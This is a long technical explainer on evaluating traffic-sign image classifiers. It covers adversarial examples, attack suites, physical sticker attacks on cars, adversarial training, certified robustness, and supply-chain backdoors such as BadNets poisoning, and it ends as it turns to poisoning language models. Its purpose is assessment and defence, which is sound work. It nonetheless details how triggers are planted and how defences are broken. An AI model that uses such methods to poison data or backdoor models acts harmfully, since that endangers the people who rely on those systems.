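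Nakkiran (2019) produced adversarial examples on which the mislabelling experiment fails, which suggests that they exploit a quirk of one classifier rather than a pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* takes up this distinction and calls such examples "adversarial bugs". Non-robust features therefore probably explain many adversarial examples, but not all.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" behind adversarial examples, and propose that the mechanism is superposition. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a network of realistic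 size, they found that training for robustness altered superposition, but they did not test whether altering superposition changed robustness. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore comes from the toy networks.

Whether adversarial examples come from bugs or from non-robust features matters to someone buying a classifier. Developers could remove a bug without losing anything, but a non-robust feature helps the classifier label ordinary images, so removing it is likely to make the classifier somewhat less accurate on them.

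### Why one attack can fool several models

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can compute an adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes transfer to linearity. The direction of the change matters more than its exact size, and the paper found that adversarial examples fill wide, continuous regions along a direction that fools the network, rather than the isolated points people had imagined. The paper suggests that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that fools one tends to fool the others.

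The paper reports a test of this using images that fooled a deep network that classifies digits. When a linear classifier also got such an image wrong, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. If it had picked at random among the nine wrong digits, the two would have agreed about 11% of the time. When the less linear network was also wrong, it agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Linearity therefore explains much of the agreement but, according to the paper, not every shared mistake.

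Non-robust features may also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same brittle patterns, and a change that reverses one of these patterns will fool both. Nakkiran's results fit this well, because the adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing about real images also failed to transfer.

Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, keeping the example classifier's parameters secret is only a partial defence. Transfer also lets a tester use adversarial examples from another network when direct attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

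### Running the evaluation

The tester should choose the norm, the size of ε and which wrong labels count as failures before running the test. Anyone who sets ε after seeing the results can pick a value that makes the classifier look good. Research papers mostly use the same few settings so that readers can compare scores, but a road-sign classifier also needs a test with changes that look like stickers.

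The next step is to run a standard public test suite, usually AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. It has no settings to tune, so a careless tester cannot easily weaken it. RobustBench uses it to rank models because researchers who design their own tests often overestimate their defences. According to the RobustBench website, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it is still unclear which approaches really work.

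A designer who relies on a fixed suite can end up with a defence against those four attacks and little else. The tester should therefore add an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Such attacks take a lot of time, and nobody can standardise them because each has to fit one defence. For this reason, RobustBench publishes both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has reported. The table lists four defences for which the two scores differ. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255.

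| Defence | AutoAttack score | Best known score | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28 | 73.10 | Attack adapted to the added component |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08 | 68.94 | Attack adapted to the added component |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | Examples transferred from the underlying network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | Repeated attacks, including a black-box one |

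If the example classifier's score fell as far as that of Stable Neural ODE, its 61% would become about 54%.

Finally, the tester looks for signs of a false pass. Standard white-box attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can hide it, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding random steps. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, whose attacks broke seven of nine defences, gives several checks for this problem. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, and attacks with many steps should not do worse than single-step attacks. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an unlimited budget should make it succeed every time, since the attacker could simply replace the picture. If a test fails any of these checks, the attack is probably at fault and the score too high.

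After that paper appeared in 2018, designers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a group of these defences in 2020, they still broke many of them. At the bottom of the RobustBench ranking, two defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 score 0.28% and 0.26%, and a third, from a 2020 preprint, scores zero. All three label about 90% of ordinary images correctly, so their clean accuracy does not reveal this weakness.

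Older robustness scores may be too high even when the model's gradients were not hidden. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a new attack for tests that measure an attack by how many pixels it changes, and compared it with the standard suite for such tests in 18 settings. The new attack was significantly stronger in 8 settings and matched the suite in 9. For one network trained to resist such changes, robust accuracy at 20 changed pixels was 78.4% under the weakest attack and 31.9% under the strongest.

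AI may reduce the expert time needed to re-test defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack published defences without human help. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since these March 2025 results, so more old robustness scores will probably fall when defences are re-tested.

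### The best scores and the pace of progress

RobustBench ranks models separately by image dataset and budget. Bunzel collected the 186 hardened models in four of these rankings, and the table gives their average accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
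|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | L₂, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 |

The best models do much better than the average. On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at L∞ 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An ordinary network without any defence scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking a day later, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%. Bunzel instead names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but it ranks second under the adaptive attack.

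Nearly all the leading models score well because of adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack as training data. Progress with this method has slowed. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, a model from a 2018 conference paper scores 44.04% and one from October 2020 scores 65.87%, a gain of almost 22 points. The current leader, published in 2024, scores about 8 points higher than the 2020 model. The April 2026 ranking contains no model published after 2024.

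Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading model, reports a study in which people labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images. They would have scored about 90% overall if they had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, which is a generous assumption. The study was small, but it suggests that at 8/255 some tiny CIFAR-10 pictures become hard for anyone to recognise, and that a perfect score is therefore the wrong target.

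Researchers' recent assessments are still pessimistic. In *Position*, an essay about the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day", and say that many evaluations still lack rigour. Salvatore and colleagues judge that human vision remains far more robust than any neural network, despite ten years of research. Both judgements seem fair for a model that fails on a quarter of its test images under attack, even allowing for the human limit of about 90%. The lack of new entries since 2024 is weaker evidence that the methods have reached their limit, because Rando and colleagues also report that the field has turned to language models, so fewer people may be working on the problem.

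### Stickers on real signs

In a digital test, the attacker controls the pixels directly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has to cope with distance, angle and light, and usually doesn't know what model the car runs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. With only black-box access, the researchers altered signs that consistently fooled the car in real driving. However, a result from one car does not show how other cars would perform.

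In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (written for the 2025 NDSS security conference), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They chose three published attacks designed to make a car miss a sign altogether, and rebuilt each one because none of the original teams had released their code. The table shows how often these attacks worked in the original papers and in the cars.

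| Attack | Year | Success on its own test model (original paper) | Success on other research models (original paper) | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 2018 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 2019 | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 2022 | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

A combination means one attack, computed on one of two research models and tried on one type of sign in one car. Each combination had three runs on the roof of a car park in sunny weather, at no more than 5 miles per hour. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The success rate of 6.67% is far below the average of 51.6% that the original papers report for transfer between research models. FTE, the strongest attack according to reported results, fooled none of the four cars, although its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle.

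The two successful combinations both involved the stop sign in the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The average, which includes the 28 failures, therefore understates the risk to drivers of that car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested one model each from four of them.

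Their leading explanation for the low success rate is that many cars remember signs. In a separate test, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, its overall chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Earlier papers mostly averaged over single video frames or stretches of road, so they would have reported 90%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated results to account for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

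Memory cannot fully explain the road test results, though. The one car without it resisted all six stop sign combinations, while the car that was fooled did remember signs. It probably matters as much that the attacks came from research models, which may have little in common with those the manufacturers use. Small differences between the rebuilt attacks and the originals could also have contributed. An attacker who extracted the model from a car would avoid the mismatch between models, but the study did not test that case on the road.

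Memory also makes it easier to trick the car into detecting a sign that isn't there. The attack has to succeed only once, because the car then keeps the false sign in memory until it has driven past. Over the same ten moments, an attack with a 10% chance of working at each one succeeds about 65% of the time. A manufacturer that relies on memory to protect against hidden stop signs should therefore test separately for false detections of speed limit signs.

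## Training for robustness and proving it

The top models in the public robustness rankings score well because of adversarial training, but even a high score does not prove that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried. Some methods do provide such proofs, but the resulting models are less accurate on ordinary images.

### Adversarial training as two nested problems

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the developer's task as one formula:

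minimise over Θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part of the formula is the tester's search for the most damaging change δ, here run on a training image x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the parameters Θ to reduce the average of these worst losses. If ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

Both parts need approximate solutions. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings the image back within the budget whenever the total change exceeds it. For the outer part, they trained the network on the altered image with its original label. Training has to alternate between the two, because a change that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so.

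The method depends on how good the inner search is. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues picked a few images and started it from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Their best models scored 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". This was optimistic, since the best CIFAR-10 model still scores only about 74% under attack.

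In principle, the formula offers a guarantee, because if the largest possible loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network. But the search finds a large loss that isn't necessarily the largest, so adversarial training may be reducing an underestimate of the worst case.

### What adversarial training costs

Ordinary training runs each image forward through the network once, then backward once to compute the adjustments. The inner search adds another pair of passes for each step. Ten steps are common, and De Palma (2026) used ten to train the comparison networks in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Training then takes roughly eleven times as much computation, not counting the extra computation for the larger network. Testing also takes a lot of computation, so the experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used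 only a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to find, because papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel looked this up for the models in the RobustBench rankings. The table gives the loss in percentage points, first for a robust model against an ordinary network of exactly the same design, then for the model with the highest robustness score against the best ordinary model of any design.

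| Images, norm and budget | Models with an exact match | Mean loss against the same design | Loss of the top robust model against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L₂, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 12.2 |

The first comparison more closely measures the loss caused by the training itself. The second also includes the best ordinary models' gains from newer designs and, in some cases, from enormous amounts of extra data. Even the first is approximate, because Bunzel took the scores for ordinary training from published sources instead of retraining the networks. For ImageNet these scores come from an older training recipe, so the true loss there is probably larger.

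A loss of 7.9 points would be serious for the example classifier, which would mislabel almost 1,000 test images instead of 200.

Developers have some control over this loss. *SORA* (2026) describes a popular variant called TRADES, which minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × maximum over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far a permitted change can shift the network's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A larger weight 1/λ makes the network more stable but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The recommended weight for CIFAR-10 is 6, but a maker of traffic-sign classifiers can choose a different one.

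A larger budget also lowers clean accuracy. De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 88% with a budget of 2/255, and a network of the same design had 78% with 8/255. Sometimes a larger budget barely improves robustness. In an experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the budget to 10/255 partway through training cut clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 50.7% to 50.9%.

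The resistance also doesn't reliably extend beyond the changes used in training. The inner search covers only those changes, so the formula doesn't push the network to resist others. This fits the failures of the XCiT-S12 network against a few freely changed pixels and of Gilmer and colleagues' digit classifier against altered backgrounds. Developers can add changes such as stickers or rotations to the inner search, but only if they anticipate them.

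### Proof by bounding the network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to a particular image alters the label the network gives it. It calculates what the network could output for all permitted inputs, without trying them one at a time. The proof succeeds if this calculation shows that the correct class scores highest for every permitted input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

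The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose two pixel values a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A unit that computes 2a − b then outputs a value between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier passes this range to the next layer, and so on to the output. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an image counts as certified only if the lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class is positive.

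The ranges are always valid but often too wide. If two units both output a, and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But the method does not track that the two values are the same, so it returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to prove something that is true.

More thorough verifiers split the problem into cases. The usual unit in these networks, a ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the verifier can treat the two cases separately and get tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every unit. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image for a network of seven layers. An assessor need not rely on the developer's own program, because public tools exist. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks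 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered theirs that year.

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. De Palma's network for the 2/255 budget classified 73% of images correctly under attack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of 500 images. The verifier ran out of time on the rest, which does not mean that attacks exist for them. A certified accuracy near zero may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's lack of robustness.

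Developers can instead train a network to be verifiable. Since interval bounds overestimate the worst loss and attacks underestimate it, the two enclose the true value:

loss under attack ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss from the bounds

Early certified training reduced the right-hand side alone, which produced networks that were easy to verify but inaccurate. Newer methods reduce a weighted mixture of both sides. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also trains the new network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". As the weight on the bounds decreased, clean and robust accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

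Another approach is to limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If a two-class network's score changes by at most K (a Lipschitz bound) per unit of L₂ distance, an image with score s keeps its label within a distance of |s|/K. For an ordinary deep network, the available bound is so large that this distance is too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore built a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

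### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network, because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take an image, make many copies with different random noise, classify each copy and return the most common answer. Formally, for a base network f, the smoothed classifier is

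g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value of the image. If the most common class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

in the L₂ (Euclidean) norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

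The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the observed p. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the most damaging network is one that divides the inputs by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For such a network, the probability of the original class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the worked example, a change of length 1 leaves a probability of at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so the majority stays the same. At length 1.16 this lower bound falls to 50%, and the majority is no longer guaranteed. The formula is the best possible if p is all we know about the network.

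Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. About 99.3% of the copies must then agree to support a lower bound of 0.99. If the bound is under one half, the classifier abstains. Even when all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. This limit is visible in the digit tables of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), where every method with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of zero from radius 1.0 onwards.

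A larger σ raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. They add a second smoothed model that chooses the level for each image, which increases the computation needed in use by about 60%.

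Prediction already takes considerable computing, because the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A manufacturer that certifies g and then installs the base network f to save time has no certificate for the network it installed. According to Sun and colleagues, an ordinary smoothed prediction, without a certificate, takes about 100 copies of each image. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would therefore need 3,000 runs of the network every second, although they can run in parallel.

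### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who work on certificates themselves, warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". They mainly argue that a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the label, which may still be wrong. For example, a model that gives every image the same label would be certified on every image.

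For the same reason, a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the image. If a sticker makes the example classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, the altered picture may well have its own certificate for "speed limit". Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and so recommend showing them only to trusted users.

This is a good argument against using certificates as an alarm in a moving car, where the correct label is unknown. It is a weaker argument against certified accuracy on a test set, where the assessor knows the labels and counts only correct answers.

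Certificates are also limited in the kinds of change they cover. Those in the usual norms typically do not cover rotations or shifts of the image, and they were not designed for backdoors. They hardly cover stickers either. A sticker over 1% of a 224 × 224 image covers about 500 pixels. If it changes their colour values by half the full range, the L₂ length of the change is about 19, far beyond a certified radius of 1.16. Patches need their own certificates, which are much more relevant to an attack by a passer-by with a sticker. The tests in *CertMask* (2025) cover square patches of 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture.

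### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows current results for the L∞ norm, in percent. The three accuracies in each row were measured on the same kind of model. The last row comes from De Palma and gives averages over six training runs; the other rows come from Melis and colleagues. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
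|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |

Within each row, the gap between robust and certified accuracy is at most about four points, and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is less than one. The gap is small because certified training produced a network simple enough to verify, but that network is weak on every measure. The adversarially trained teacher for the same perturbation size had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% robust accuracy.

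For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%, from a special design called SortNet. The best robust accuracy is 73.71%, 33 points higher. Some of this difference is due to size, since most of the certified models have only seven layers. But size doesn't explain all of it, because De Palma could not certify any of 500 images for an adversarially trained network of the same seven-layer design.

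Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy in the L₂ norm is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's data is 87.28%, at a larger L₂ budget of 0.5.

For a long time, only smoothing could certify robustness on full-size ImageNet pictures. Hu and colleagues' network with two billion parameters now reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. An earlier network of this type had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% at that radius with smoothing in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 57%, although their guarantee is only probabilistic. At radius 1.5, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives a certified accuracy of 32.7%. The strongest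 ImageNet results come from smoothing with diffusion models, which are image generators used here to remove the noise before classification. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), these diffusion-based methods take 9 to 12 times as long to run as its own method, which is less accurate.

### Combining a proof with a test

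The example classifier had a robust accuracy of 61% at L∞ 8/255. Suppose a verifier certifies 38% of the same 10,000 test images at the same budget. The tester then has a successful attack on 3,900 images and the verifier has a proof for 3,800. The remaining 2,300 have neither, so the worst-case accuracy on all 10,000 images lies between 38% and 61%. Better attacks can lower the upper figure, and better verifiers can raise the lower one.

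Certified accuracy and robust accuracy bound a model's worst-case accuracy only if both figures are for that model, under the same norm and budget. In Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, combining the teacher's robust accuracy of 41.99% with the student's certified accuracy of 35.84% would give a plausible range that describes neither network. The student's worst-case accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%.

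Comparing radii across different norms is just as misleading. Spread evenly over every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, an L₂ smoothing radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by only about 0.8 of a brightness step. That is less than a tenth of the change allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255, even though 8/255 is only about 0.03.

### When to ask for training, a certificate or neither

Adversarial training makes sense when the developer can describe the likely attack well enough to search for it during training, and when attacks are frequent or harmful enough to justify the loss of accuracy. By Raff and colleagues' rule, the example classifier's loss of 7.9 points is worthwhile only if more than about 8% of its inputs are attacks. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about one input in 1,100. Attacks on road signs are probably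 rarer than that, so the maker should at least try a variant that loses less accuracy. An assessor who asks for adversarial training should also ask for the clean accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, and for tests with changes that the training did not include.

A certificate is worth requesting when a single undiscovered attack could do great harm, a realistic attack fits within a small, well-defined budget, and the task is easy enough for a certified model to remain useful. Digit recognition is easy enough, with 94% certified accuracy and almost 99% clean accuracy. Sorting photographs into ten classes is too hard at a budget of 8/255, because the certified classifier mislabels nearly half of all ordinary pictures, which no car maker could accept. Traffic signs are probably somewhere in between, because they were designed to be easy to tell apart, but the developer would have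 to measure this. For stickers, the assessor should ask for a patch certificate instead of one in the L∞ or L₂ norm.

Robust training and proofs of robustness do little against someone who puts a bag over a sign, and they aren't worth the effort where attacks are rare and a map or a second sensor catches the error. They also don't protect against a dishonest supplier who plants a backdoor. A network can resist every small change to its test images and still contain one, because the trigger may be a larger change that neither the simulated attacks nor the proof covered.

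## Tracing data and weights to keep backdoors out

Robustness and accuracy tests don't reveal backdoors, so an assessor has to ask where a classifier's data and weights came from and who could have altered them along the way.

### How a network learns a trigger

A training algorithm lowers the total loss on whatever images it receives. If an attacker has slipped in images that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label t, the total has two parts:

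Σ L(F(x), z) over the clean images + Σ L(F(x′), t) over the poisoned images

Here x is a clean image with correct label z, and x′ is an image with the trigger. Because the clean images don't contain the trigger, a rule such as "a yellow square means speed limit" lowers the second sum and leaves the first almost unchanged. A network with millions of parameters can learn this rule as well as the ordinary ones. Clean accuracy depends only on images like those in the first sum, so it stays about the same.

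Gu and colleagues explain their BadNets results by imagining two networks. One classifies the sign, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network when the trigger is present. A dishonest supplier usually could not deliver this pair, because the buyer specifies the architecture. But training on poisoned data produced a single network, with the specified architecture, that performed both functions. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data.

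The digit attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. Poisoning a larger share made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on clean digits, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to poison fewer images.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. For the three backdoored traffic-sign networks described earlier, this rate was above 90%, and clean accuracy was at most three percentage points below that of the honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give any wrong label when it saw a yellow square. It classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of signs with the square. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, eight points below its clean accuracy. Some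 errors on such images therefore occur without a backdoor, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with an honestly trained network's errors.

Retraining on Swedish signs had weakened the original backdoor, so Gu and colleagues tried strengthening it before handing over the network. After the same retraining on clean images, one network with a strengthened backdoor correctly classified 45.1% of signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for a network without a backdoor. On clean signs, the figures were 68.3% and 72.7%. A buyer without a backdoor-free network for comparison would probably have attributed the 68.3% to the difficulty of the task.

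### What a clean test set can rule out

Suppose that none of the 200 errors made by the invented traffic-sign classifier was a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. If this error had a true rate of p per image, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 images would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, so the maker can be 95% confident that the classifier makes this error on at most about 3 in 10,000 ordinary images. If only 500 of the test images show stop signs, only those 500 could have produced the error, and the limit on the error rate for stop signs is 3/500, or 0.6%.

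The test included no stop signs with a trigger, so the formula becomes (1 − p)⁰. This equals 1 for every p, which means the result is compatible with any attack success rate from 0% to 100%. Testing another million ordinary photographs would tighten the limit for ordinary photographs a hundredfold but would not narrow this range.

The trigger could also be something that occurs naturally, such as a common sticker. If it appears in one of every 50,000 ordinary photographs, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains none. Even if one did turn up, it would add one error to the other 200.

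The origin of the test images matters too. If the maker randomly splits one supplier's images into a training set and a test set, poisoned images will end up in both. When a backdoored classifier gives a poisoned test image the attacker's label, the test counts the answer as correct because it matches the label on file. The maker should collect and label at least some of the test images independently.

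### Where a backdoor can get in

In *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, Herpig (2020) counts everything needed to develop a model as part of its supply chain, including data, tools, services and hardware, and notes that the chain extends further if the system keeps learning in use. For a classifier, an assessor should trace at least the five entry points in this table.

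| Entry point | Check | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Provenance records, hashes of the delivered files | Whether the images were already poisoned when the records began |
| Labelling | Independent second labels for a random sample | Poisoned images whose labels are correct |
| Outsourced training | Access logs, signed delivery | Whether someone with legitimate access planted a backdoor |
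| Pretrained weights | Hash and signature compared with the publisher's | Whether the publisher is honest, or was deceived by its own suppliers |
| Model code | Code review, signed versions, file formats that cannot run code | A backdoor in the weights |

A provenance record lists where data came from and what people did to it afterwards, but it often begins too late. Herpig gives the example of a picture uploaded to a social network and later scraped by a third party to train a face recognition system. Its record may name the scraper but not the person who took or edited the picture.

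A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A digital signature also identifies who signed the file. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance issued with cyber security agencies from seven other countries, New Zealand's NCSC (2026) warns that these methods only verify that data matches its source and do not cover changes made before publication. A dishonest supplier can therefore publish a backdoored model with a valid hash.

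Hashes also help only if people check them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models, with 39 in all. One well-known network did not match its published hash, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the developer had forgotten to update the hash, but a tampered file would also have caused a mismatch. Another 22 listings had no hash. This survey is old and covers only one collection, so it does not show how carefully people check downloads today.

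Sample audits look at the data itself. If a share s of the images is poisoned and an auditor inspects m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

Suppose the example classifier's maker buys 100,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned. Inspecting 1,000 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 3,000 gives 95%. At ten seconds per image, 3,000 images take one person a little over eight hours, which is a small amount of work for a car maker. But these percentages hold only if the auditor recognises a poisoned image on sight. That is a reasonable assumption for a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but much less so if the attacker has altered the picture subtly and left the label correct.

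Outsourced training is harder to check because the supplier legitimately controls every step. Access logs can show that an outsider opened the training data or replaced a file, but the supplier keeps the logs, and its own staff are expected to appear in them. The buyer could repeat the training and compare the results, but this would cost about as much as the buyer hoped to save by outsourcing.

The guidance from New Zealand's NCSC also suggests training several models on different data sets and investigating where their outputs differ. For backdoors, this is more useful in deployment than in testing, because a backdoored model will mostly agree with the others until the trigger appears. A majority vote should then override the backdoored model's output, provided that the models do not share a supplier. The guidance notes that training several models may be impractical where the risk is lower,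 since it takes more resources.

The last entry point is code. Someone who can change the training program may be able to plant a backdoor even if the stored images and labels are clean, so the maker has to review that program and control who can edit it. A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when a user opens it. According to the same guidance, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. File formats that store only weights largely prevent this kind of malware, but they don't stop a backdoor in the weights, which works through the network's normal arithmetic.

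### How little poisoned data is enough

The most striking recent results on small amounts of poisoned data concern language models, which produce text rather than class labels. Developers train them on far more data than any traffic-sign classifier needs.

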